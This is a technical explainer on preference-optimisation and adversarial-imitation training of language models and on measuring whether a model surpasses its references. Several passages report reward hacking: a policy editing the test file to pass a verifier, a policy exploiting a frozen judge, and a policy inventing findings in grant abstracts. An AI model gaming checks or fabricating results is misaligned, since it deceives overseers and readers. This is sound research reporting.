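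In the experiments, SPIN's gradients (the signals that set the size and direction of each parameter change) fell in magnitude from near 10,000 to about 0.0001, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. After three rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 66.7% on four multiple-choice benchmarks with SPIF and 64.8% with SPIN. The same model averaged 64.9% with plain supervised fine-tuning and 63.2% before any of this fine-tuning. In a six-round run, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third round.

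Li and colleagues take the levelling off as support for their theory that the imitation target sets a "capacity ceiling". The result is consistent with the theory, but benchmark scores can flatten for many reasons, and multiple-choice tests don't show whether the model's written answers had reached the level of the references or had been above it from the start. Their framework also covers methods in which a judge compares the policy's answers with one another. In these methods, training moves the policy towards what the judge prefers rather than towards the stored answers.

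### How much the rejected answers contribute

SPIN and supervised fine-tuning have the same ideal endpoint, which raises the question of what the rejected answers add. Pan and colleagues study a close relative of SPIN in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the policy supplies fresh rejected answers throughout training. When β is small, they show, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately β/2 times the gradient of

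SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The rejected answers barely appear in this expression. Early in training, the loss pushes the log-probability of each chosen answer up and that of each rejected answer down with about equal force. But the rejected answers are samples from the policy itself, so the loss pushes common answers down more often than rare ones. Since the probabilities must sum to one, these downward pushes cancel on average, leaving only the pull towards the references and a weak KL penalty.

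Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tülu 3 project. They measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat answers. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the win rate was 35.8% after further supervised fine-tuning on the best available answers and 37.6% after DPO with the same chosen answers and new rejected ones. On a smaller dataset, the figures were 18.7% and 19.0%. In this setting, DPO with every policy answer labeled "rejected" gave only slightly better results than supervised fine-tuning and took more compute.

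SPIN differs slightly because its rejected answers come from a copy of the policy that stays frozen for a whole round. The cancellation holds at the start of each round and weakens as the policy moves away from the copy. This may be why SPIN helped the Mistral model even though another pass of supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered its average from 58.14 to 57.23.

The quality of the chosen answers also matters more than that of the rejected answers when the labels come from comparing the texts. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained on different pairs. When the worst answer was always rejected, improving the chosen answer from fourth-best to best raised the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, rejecting the second-best answer instead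 of the worst lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

The quality of the chosen answer and its gap over the rejected one usually rise together, so Pan and colleagues varied them separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4. They conclude that the chosen answers effectively set a ceiling on performance. Their experiments don't test that directly, since they never compare the trained model's answers with the chosen ones. They do show that improving the chosen answers helps much more than making the rejected ones worse.

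In one experiment, weak chosen answers seem to have directly harmed the model. On the smaller dataset, training it to prefer the fourth-best answer to the worst cut its score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 66.5, even though the labels in those pairs were correct according to the reward model.

### Pairs in which the model is better than both answers

A correct preference label can mislead because it records only which of two answers is better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. Each training pair has a chosen answer worth 8 and a rejected one worth 6. The preference is right, but the model can get worse if training makes answers like the chosen one more common.

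The winning answer in a preference pair may be worse than what the model being trained would write. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wanted to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and found that about 80% of the dataset's winning answers came from models ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The share of winners that were actually worse than Llama's own answers may be lower, because a weaker model can still write the better answer to a particular prompt, especially when a judge has picked that answer from several.

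DPO leaves it open whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose losses that settle the direction in advance, which they call anchored preference optimisation, or APO. Write r(y) for β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so that a positive value means the answer has become more likely since training began. The two main versions are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r(w)) + σ(r(l))

APO-down loss = σ(r(w)) − σ(r(w) − r(l)).

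APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits a model whose own answers are worse than the chosen ones. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both, but the rejected one more. It suits a model whose answers are better than the chosen ones but that can still learn from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. In both methods, the updates shrink as an answer's likelihood moves far from its starting value, which limits how much any one pair can change the model.

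At the start of APO-down training, the two terms of the loss push the chosen answer's probability equally in opposite directions, so only the rejected answer's probability changes. As that probability falls, the term that widens the gap between the answers weakens, and the other term starts to lower the chosen answer's probability too.

Suppose the strong model is trained on a pair in which a reference-grade answer is chosen and a poor one is rejected. If APO-zero doubles the weight of reference-grade answers and halves that of poor ones, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the share of answers better than the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and mean quality drops from 8.05 to 7.85. If APO-down instead halves the weight of reference-grade answers and cuts that of poor ones to a quarter, the share rises to 0.76 and mean quality to 8.48, so the model improves even though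 the references are worse than its typical answer.

This works so well because the example has only one other kind of answer that can gain probability, and it is the best kind. Nothing in the APO-down loss identifies a better answer. In a real model, the freed probability could also go to repetition or nonsense, so the method relies on the model already tending to produce good answers.

### Results by dataset

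D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four sets of preference pairs from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set for 18 passes, saved the model after every pass, and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before training. The table gives the change from that score, in percentage points, for the best of the 18 saved models and the average across all 18.

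| Chosen and rejected answers | Source of the chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other models' answers, ranked by a judge | Mostly weaker models | 1.10 / −0.74 | 0.80 / −1.99 | 2.70 / 0.64 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked by a judge | The model itself | 4.00 / 0.56 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 3.65 / 1.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision, and the model's original | The model, with improvements | 0.55 / −1.68 | 7.65 / 2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
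| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, and the model's | A stronger model | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

The results for pairs from other models and for revised answers match the prediction. APO-down did best when most of the chosen answers came from weaker models, and APO-zero did best by a wide margin when the chosen answers were improved versions of the model's own. Training on the revised pairs with APO-down lowered the average score by more than five points. When the judge ranked two of the model's own answers, the better one was only slightly above the model's usual level. On these pairs, APO-zero produced the best single model, but APO-down had the best average.

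The most important result for a model that has passed its references is APO-down's advantage on the pairs from weaker models, which is modest. Its lead over DPO is close to the variation in averages between saved models, which was about a point. Picking the best of 18 models by their scores on the test itself also inflates every method's score. A second test, AlpacaEval 2, gives some support. Training on these pairs with losses that push the chosen answers up made the model worse, lowering its score by 2.4 points with APO-zero and 5.7 with a similar loss called KTO-pair. The score rose by 2.4 points with APO-down and 2.9 with DPO.

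DPO may have done well there because it came to behave like APO-down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked likelihoods on held-out pairs and found that the likelihood of the chosen answers under DPO stayed high at first, as it does under APO-zero, and later fell. A developer who uses DPO with weak references may therefore get some protection by accident, and how much will depend on when training stops.

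Like SPIN's pairs, those in the last row of the table are labeled by source, and GPT-4 Turbo's answer is always the chosen one. The labels should mostly have been right, since GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the other model. Yet supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, which gained 2.45 points at best and 0.49 on average, did better than every loss that uses pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that these losses exploit any difference between the two sides, including differences in style unrelated to quality. Eighteen passes over one fixed set of pairs is harsher than SPIN's two passes per round with fresh answers, so the result doesn't contradict SPIN's gains. But it does suggest that labeling by source can cause trouble even while the demonstrator is clearly better than the model.

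A developer choosing between APO-zero and APO-down has to know whether the model's answers are better than the chosen ones, and in a large dataset this will vary from prompt to prompt. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose, as future work, scoring each pair with a reward model and picking the loss accordingly. Filtered DPO takes the simpler approach of dropping pairs whose chosen answer scores below the model's own.

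### Anchors that hold the chosen answer up

Other researchers regard the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood as a defect of DPO and add a term to prevent it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, worked with models that answer questions about images. They noticed that DPO often made the chosen answers less likely, and argued that this can do harm because chosen answers "are often of high quality". Their method, mDPO, adds

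−log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − δ),

with δ set to zero by default. The term is smallest when the chosen answer is much more likely than it was under the starting model, so it counteracts any fall.

On a benchmark that measures invented details in image descriptions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.96 on a six-point scale when trained with mDPO, compared with 2.28 with DPO. The share of answers with invented details fell from 56% to 42%. It is unclear from this comparison how much the anchor contributed, because mDPO also trains the model to prefer the original image to a cropped one. Wang and colleagues credit that training with much of the improvement.

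Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, go further and do without the starting model. Their loss has three parts:

- The anchor is −log π(w) with a small weight, which is the loss of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer.
- A penalty applies when individual tokens of the rejected answer become very unlikely, because rejected answers often contain sound grammar and partly correct reasoning.
- A margin term pushes the two answers apart until the chosen one's log-probability is 1.5 higher, and then drops to exactly zero.

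Once a pair reaches the margin, the anchor is the only part of the loss that still favours one answer over the other, so training becomes supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. If the rejected answer was better, the token penalty keeps it from disappearing, but no part of the loss makes it more common than the chosen answer.

Afanasyev and Iov report better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They started with base models and first fine-tuned each one, with supervision, on part of UltraFeedback. For small models at that stage, the dataset's winning answers were probably better than the models' own in most cases, so it was sensible to keep the likelihood of those answers high.

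The same anchor further limits a model that already writes better answers than its references. Under plain DPO, such a model can lower the loss by making both answers in a pair less likely, which leaves more probability for better ones. With the anchor, doing so adds to the loss. A model that usually writes answers scoring 9, trained on a pair scoring 8 and 6, would be penalized for making the 8 less likely.

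## Adversarial training in which a judge looks for the reference

SPIN builds its classifier from the policy's own probabilities. Other forms of adversarial imitation train a separate judge, often called a discriminator or critic, to distinguish the demonstrator's answers from the policy's. They reward the policy for answers that the judge classifies as the demonstrator's. The judge's training continues as the policy changes, so the policy can't exploit the same error in the judge for long.

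These methods need only a collection of good answers, without rankings of the policy's outputs or a program to check them. That makes the methods attractive for tasks such as writing fiction or grant proposals. But the judge still learns from labels that mark each answer's source, as SPIN does.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The best-known version comes from simulated robotics. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted simulated bodies to learn to walk and run from recordings of an expert, without access to the score the expert had learned from. Their method, GAIL, borrows from image generators that learn by fooling a classifier. Each round has three steps:

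1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program records what it does in each situation.
2. The judge trains on these records and the expert's. It learns to output D, the probability that a given record is the expert's.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step towards behaviour with a higher D. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies stops it from changing too much at once.

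For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. Notation differs between papers, and Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the behaviour came from the policy.

GAIL is designed to match an expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon show that its objective amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the policy's behaviour and the expert's.

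### What the best possible judge rewards

Suppose the judge trains on equal numbers of answers from the demonstrator, d, and the policy, π. Its training maximises

Σ [d(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y))].

A judge with enough capacity can choose D separately for each answer. Setting the derivative to zero gives d(y)/D(y) = π(y)/(1 − D(y)), and therefore

D(y) = d(y) / (d(y) + π(y)).

The formula is a matter of counting. Take 100 answers from the demonstrator in the example and 100 from the strong model. The pile contains 10 better answers from the demonstrator and 60 from the model, so a better answer drawn from it is the demonstrator's with probability 10/70, or 0.14. If D is the reward, the three kinds of answer earn the following amounts:

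| Policy the judge trained against | Poor (4) | Reference-grade (7) | Better (9) | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Strong model | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Copy of the demonstrator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These are good rewards for the weak model. The better answer earns the most because the weak model gives it only half as often as the demonstrator does. An answer that improves on the usual reference can therefore score above it, so the objective is not capped.

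For the strong model, a poor answer receives almost five times as much reward as one better than the reference, because the strong model rarely writes poor answers and a poor answer is therefore more likely to be the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers with more than the average reward of 0.36, which here are the reference-grade answers and the poor ones.

The average reward doesn't indicate quality either. It equals the sum of dπ/(d + π), and each term is at most a quarter of d + π, with equality only when d = π. The total therefore can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when the policy copies the demonstrator. The strong model has the lowest average reward of the three.

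In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 simulated agents to compare design choices, including other rewards computed from D, such as log D, −log(1 − D) and the sum of the two. All three rise with D, so they rank the answers in the same order as D does. With the best judge, the sum equals log(d/π), which is the score that SPIN arrives at.

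A judge that learns from pairs also trains the model to match its reference. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) use such a judge to train a student model from a stronger teacher's text alone, a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). According to *SODA* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, the student starts with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, while the judge learns to score those answers above the student's. The two then train against each other, with the judge's score as the student's reward. If the judge learns under the Bradley–Terry model, its ideal score is log(d/π) plus a constant, where d is the teacher's distribution and π is the student's. Ye and colleagues report that GAD consistently beats fine-tuning on the teacher's text and that the student "rivals" its teacher,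 as one would expect from a matching objective that works well.

### Judges that fall short of the ideal

The numbers in the table apply to a judge that has finished training against the current policy and can distinguish a 7 from a 9. Real judges often meet neither condition, and either failure can protect a strong model from being penalized for exceeding the reference.

A judge that stopped learning while the model was weak still rewards better answers most, at 0.67, however good the policy has become. A judge that lags only partly gives rewards between these and an up-to-date judge's. If half of the policy answers in its training came from the weak model and half from the strong one, the rewards would be 0.27 for poor answers, 0.67 for reference-grade ones and 0.24 for better ones. Better answers still get the lowest reward, but poor answers no longer get a high one. Several of the methods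 below mix old policy answers into the judge's training for stability, and may get some of this effect by accident.

Next, suppose the judge recognises poor answers but can't tell reference-grade answers from better ones. Reference-grade and better answers together make up 90% of the demonstrator's answers and 95% of the strong model's. The judge then gives a reward of 0.67 for a poor answer and 0.49 for any other. Training raises the share of poor answers to the demonstrator's 10%, and if it keeps the other two kinds in their existing proportion, mean quality falls only from 8.05 to 7.84. A matching objective lowers the policy's quality only along the dimensions that the judge can distinguish.

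A KL penalty that holds the policy near a strong starting model also helps, but only if it is large. The table below gives the point at which neither the judge nor the policy can improve, if training starts from the strong model and D is the reward.

| β | Share of better answers | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 7.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 6.9 |

The language-model experiments described below mostly used values between 0.001 and 0.05. Near 0.001, the penalty steadies training but hardly changes where it ends up.

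### RARO and the option to call a tie

As the distribution of the policy's answers approaches that of the references, a judge that scores one answer at a time ends up guessing, and the reward becomes mostly noise even before the policy overtakes the references. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses this with RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), in which the judge compares two answers and may call a tie. One language model acts as both policy and judge.

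The judge reads a question with one expert answer and one policy answer, reasons about them, and names the first, the second or a tie. The rewards are

judge: 1 for naming the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie, 0 otherwise

policy: 1 if the judge names the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie, 0 otherwise.

On the two mathematical tasks, the judge receives 0.55 for calling a tie and the policy receives 0.6. A judge that maximises its reward therefore calls a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. Once the policy matches the expert, every comparison is a tie and every answer receives 0.6. This constant reward leaves the policy unchanged. Without the tie option, the judge would have to guess, and the resulting random rewards of 0 or 1 would push the policy in random directions. On poetry, the judge receives 0.5 for a tie.

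The constant reward also gives the policy nothing extra for a better answer at that point, and beyond it the judge's training works against improvement. Cai and colleagues describe the judge as picking the better answer, but they reward it for finding the expert's. If the policy writes the better poem and the judge picks it, the policy receives a reward of 1 and the judge receives 0, so the next update makes the judge less likely to make that choice again. A fully trained judge of this kind would give the strong model an average reward of 0.64 for an answer that is poor or only as good as the reference, and 0.06 for a better one.

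The experiments were well below that point, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. RARO brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 54.4% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a verifier. On DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% before training, 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with a verifier. Rewarding the model's reasoning according to how likely it made the reference answer gave 49.3%.

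Cai and colleagues also tried three rounds of DPO, always using the expert's answer as the chosen one, which is close to SPIN. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 42.3% after fine-tuning to 36.9% after one round and 32.8% after three. Source labels seem to be much more useful with a judge that reasons about the content of an answer than with a loss on the policy's own probabilities.

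Some direct evidence suggests that this judge learned about correctness and not only style. When the judge picked the winners in a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's own answers to each DeepMath problem, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. None of those answers came from an expert, so the judge must have been using something correlated with correctness.

Removing the tie option lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.9 points, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Removing the judge's reasoning instead lowered accuracy more, to 35.9%, because the judge then called every comparison a tie. Training without a store of past answers lowered it to 35.4%, as the policy cycled through old tricks that the judge no longer recognized. In the full method, the judge settled at ties in about 70% of comparisons.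 The policy still got most test problems wrong, so it can't have matched the expert. Many of the ties were presumably errors that the judge failed to catch.

For poetry, the references were published poems from the Poetry Foundation. After RARO training, GPT-5, as an outside evaluator, preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% before training and 5.9% with supervised fine-tuning. A model whose poems were as good as the references would win half of these comparisons. Picking out the expert's poem was therefore still usually a fair way to pick the better one, and the experiment couldn't show what RARO does to a model that writes better poems than its references.

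### RAL and the size of the judge

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) returns to a judge that scores single answers, but makes it a separate model that can be much larger than the policy. The method, RAL (reinforced adversarial learning), uses the judge's probability D as the policy's only reward, apart from a format check. The judge is given the question and the final answer, but not the reasoning. RAL skips updates to the judge while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%, to keep it from improving too fast for the policy to learn from.

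That safeguard would do little to help the strong model in the example. The best possible judge there is right exactly 75% of the time, so the rule would rarely keep the judge from reaching that ideal.

Three of the tasks have checkable answers, which Bou and colleagues used only for evaluation. These tasks are multiplying four-digit numbers, solving a version of Countdown in which the model edits a Python file, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives average reward for Countdown and accuracy for the other two.

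| Task | Judge the same size as the policy | Largest judge | Verifier as reward | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.861 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown in code | 0.718 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Chemical formulas | 0.773 | 0.816 | 0.679 | 0.945 |

A larger judge helped on all three tasks. The largest judge had 4 billion parameters for multiplication, where the policy had 0.6 billion, and 32 billion for the other two tasks. RAL's small leads over the verifier on multiplication and Countdown are within the margins of error, and the RAL runs were longer. Its lead on chemical formulas is clear. Bou and colleagues suggest that the model learned nothing from the verifier on problems where every attempt failed, while the judge could still score a near miss above other wrong answers. Plain fine-tuning did best on chemical formulas, so that task may not have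 needed much reasoning.

These results show that a judge can learn a notion of correctness from source labels alone. They can't show whether the method limits a policy to the level of its references, because every reference was correct, which made matching the references the same goal as being correct. Suppose the demonstrator is always right and the policy is right with probability p. The best judge gives a reward of 1/(1 + p) for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As the policy improves, the reward for a right answer falls from 1 towards 0.5, but it always stays above the reward for a wrong answer.

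When the references are imperfect, the two goals are no longer the same. If 80% of the references are right and the policy is right 95% of the time, a judge that can recognise errors gives a reward of 0.46 for a right answer and 0.80 for a wrong one. Error rates of that size are realistic; Zhu and Kang found them in the BIRD database questions. Using a larger judge helped in all three tasks, but here it would make the problem worse because it would recognise the errors more reliably. Bou and colleagues did not test this case.

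### Why the judge has to keep learning

A frozen judge can't learn to penalise a policy for being too good, but the policy can learn to exploit it. Bou and colleagues tested one on a task in which the policy writes abstracts of research papers and the references are all biomedical. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the real one. The policy's reward climbed steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic. When the judge trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed varied.

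The formula for D explains the difference. When oysters appear in most of the policy's abstracts and almost none of the references, they become a sign of the policy, and a judge that is still being trained stops rewarding them. The same mechanism lowers the reward for the strong model's better answers, because the judge penalises whatever the policy produces more often than the demonstrator does, whether that is a trick or an improvement. One partial remedy is to relabel some of the policy's best answers as positive examples.

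### Grant abstracts that fool experts

In the most ambitious RAL experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy was given the title of a grant funded by the US National Institutes of Health and wrote an abstract for it. A 235-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward, with no verifier. Evaluators then saw the real abstract and a generated one for the same title, and tried to pick out the generated one. The fooling rate is how often they chose wrongly, so 50% means they could not tell the two apart.

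| Writer | Fooling rate, human experts |
|---|---|
| Policy after RAL | 55% |
| Policy before training | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% |

The experts, who held or were studying for doctorates in biomedical fields, were fooled 55% of the time, which is consistent with chance given the margin of error of nine points. A panel of five language models was harder to fool. The trained policy fooled it 35% of the time and every other writer at most 4%, so detectable differences remained.

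The evaluators judged where a text came from, not how good the proposal was, so the 55% result does not show that the policy surpassed its references. A generated abstract that was clearly better than the real one could be easier to identify for that reason. The untrained policy, an open model released in 2025, also fooled experts more often than three much newer commercial models did, and few people would conclude from this that it writes the best science. The commercial models may just have a more recognisable style.

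The sample abstracts show a more troubling gap between resemblance and quality. Real grant abstracts usually describe preliminary findings, so the trained policy learned to include them. One sample reports that a new nanomedicine worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in development. Another reports the discovery of a protein that young blood stem cells need. The policy received only a title, so it had no findings to report. An honest abstract would have said so, but this would have made it look unlike the references and lowered its reward. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the policy and the judge real results, which would at least let the judge notice invented ones.

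### VARL, which multiplies the judge's score by a verifier's

Where a verifier exists but misses part of what people want, a judge can fill the gap. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, set the reward to

verifier's result (1 or 0) × D.

VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning) gives no reward to an answer that fails the verifier's check, and gives a passing answer more reward if the judge takes it for the demonstrator's. It raised accuracy at fixing bugs in short Python programs from 50% to 65%, while the edits stayed about as small as a human programmer's. When trained with the verifier alone, the model passed the tests by rewriting whole programs, and training with the judge alone did not raise accuracy. The judge was a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the result fits the finding from RAL that a judge needs to be large to recognize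 correct answers without a verifier.

In the strong model's example, assume that reference-grade and better answers pass the check and poor ones fail. Multiplying the judge's reward by the result of the check then cuts the reward for poor answers from 0.67 to 0 and leaves the rewards for reference-grade and better answers at 0.70 and 0.14. This removes the worst fault of the judge-only reward, but a reference-grade answer still gets five times the reward of a better one. Training would settle where the policy always passes the check and gives eight reference-grade answers for every better one, which is the demonstrator's ratio. Mean quality would then be 7.2, above the demonstrator's 6.9 but well below the 8.26 that training with the same verifier alone could reach.

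VARL also lets the developer choose what the judge sees. For stories, Damani and colleagues had a language model reduce each text to a short description of its plot, style and tone, because a judge that read full stories relied heavily on length, and training became unstable. If the description leaves out whatever makes a strong policy's answers better than the references, the judge can't penalize it. A developer could in principle use the judge to match the references only on tone or edit size, and leave everything else to the verifier.

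In the story experiment, the "verifier" was a language model that compared the policy's story with the human one and passed the policy if its story won. This lets the policy exceed the references by more than a plain check does. With ties counted as half a win, the strong model would settle at a mean quality of about 7.5. In practice, the policy started far below its references, and its win rate against the human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%.

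Training on the comparison alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. This is a reason to accept the judge's pull towards the references when the goal is varied fiction. Damani and colleagues write that their approach sometimes yields "human-like policies with superhuman performance", but their one head-to-head comparison with human work doesn't support this, since the policy lost nearly four times in five.

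### Runs in which the policy passed its references

None of these language-model experiments trained a policy known to be better overall than its references, so the prediction for the strong model remains untested. In some narrower cases, a policy did end up better than its references.

The oldest examples of a policy outscoring its expert are in the original GAIL experiments. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the policy scored 4,840 after training on 25 recordings, while the expert averaged 4,463. On Humanoid, a walking task, it scored 10,362 after training on 240 recordings, while the expert averaged 9,575. The policy led by about 8% on both tasks, so it was not a perfect copy, which would have matched the expert's average. On Humanoid, the expert's scores also varied more across runs, with a standard deviation of 1,751, compared with 61 for the policy. Perhaps the policy had learned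 the expert's usual gait without its occasional bad runs.

Orsini and colleagues give a reason for caution about such results. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so a policy can collect more of it by making an episode last longer. On tasks such as Humanoid, an episode ends early if the robot falls, so the policy gains reward by staying upright, whatever the expert did. They found that this bias, rather than imitation, drove much of the learning on such tasks. HalfCheetah isn't among the tasks they list as having episodes of varying length, so its lead needs another explanation. Neither lead came from the judge detecting better behaviour.

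VARL comes closest to a language-model case. Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown in code, with a verifier that the model could cheat by editing the test file. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated this way. Trained with the verifier alone, the model cheated almost all the time, and KL penalties of up to 0.01 left the rate above 96%. Trained with VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, less often than its reference demonstrations, and its accuracy on the real task rose from 20% to 60%.

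The formula for D implies that this shouldn't last. If a tenth of the references cheat and only a hundredth of the policy's answers do, the best judge gives a reward of about 0.9 for cheating and about 0.5 for an honest solution, and the verifier passes both. Training should then bring cheating back up to 10%. In the run, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to almost nothing and stayed there. Damani and colleagues think the judge learned to treat cheating as a sign that an answer came from the policy while cheating was common. After that, the policy may have cheated too rarely to give reinforcement learning many cheating answers to reward. The model kept its lead over the references because the judge and the policy never reached the objective's equilibrium, and a longer run or a judge that learned faster might have erased that lead.

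## Measuring whether a model has passed its references

Whether these methods help or harm a model depends largely on whether its answers are already better than the reference answers. The training loss and most rewards don't show this, so someone has to compare the two sets of answers.

### A blind comparison

A developer can test a policy against its references in five steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the dataset that supplies the references. Leave out any that the policy has already trained on, because it may recite the stored answer.
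2. Sample an answer to each prompt from the policy, with the settings its users will get.
3. Remove names and other clues to the source, give both answers the same formatting, and shuffle their order.
4. Ask people who could do the task themselves which answer is better, and let them call a tie.
5. Count a win for the policy as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Report the average for each type of prompt as well as overall.

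A reference-free metric, which scores an answer without using the reference, can replace the people in step 4. The developer should first check it against human raters on a sample of pairs, since AI judges have their own biases.

A metric that measures closeness to the reference, such as ROUGE-L, can't show whether a model has passed its references, because it scores both better and worse answers below an exact copy of the reference.

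Counting a tie as half a win also matters. Some benchmarks count ties as full wins and treat 50% as the point where the model matches its references. The table applies both rules to the example from the first section, comparing each writer's answers with the demonstrator's.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus ties | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 9% | 41.5% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 29.8% |
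| Copy of the demonstrator | 17% | 66% | 17% | 83% | 50% |
| Strong model | 57.5% | 34.5% | 8% | 92% | 74.8% |

The weak model loses more than five times as often as it wins, but counting ties as wins makes it seem to have caught up. If each tie counts as half a win instead, a copy of the demonstrator scores 50% however common ties are.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the policy wins 55 of 100 comparisons against its references, with no ties. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 45% to 65%. A policy exactly as good as its references would win 55 or more out of 100 about 18% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the policy is better than its references.

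A developer needs more comparisons when the policy's lead is smaller. To have an 80% chance of getting an interval for the win rate that lies wholly above 50%, the developer needs about 85 comparisons if the policy's true win rate is 65%, 190 if it is 60%, and 780 if it is 55%.

Several ratings of the same prompt provide less information than the same number of ratings spread over different prompts. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks. They sampled each model three times per task and had three graders assess each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The margin of error around 50% would be 2.2 points if all of these were independent, and 6.6 points if the nine verdicts on each task always agreed. The true figure lies between the two, and a developer can estimate it by resampling whole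 tasks instead of single verdicts.

Raters also make mistakes. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and graders erred independently, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, and a policy that was really better on 75% of prompts would appear to win on 66%. Independent errors shrink a lead without reversing it, but errors that raters share can reverse it, for instance if most of them favour longer answers.

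It is hard to hide from graders which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but left the style and content of the work unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who recognised these habits could have favoured or penalised the model's work.

### What an average can hide

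If a policy wins 80% of its comparisons with the references on 60 explanations and 25% on 40 calculations, its overall win rate is 58%. A developer who saw only the overall rate might stop training on the references altogether, even for calculations, where the reference is usually better. Win rates by category need more data than the overall rate does, because a 25% win rate on 40 prompts has a margin of error of 13 points.

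The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a GDPval win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks, compared with 45% on spreadsheets, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slide decks. File format may not fully explain the gap, since the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

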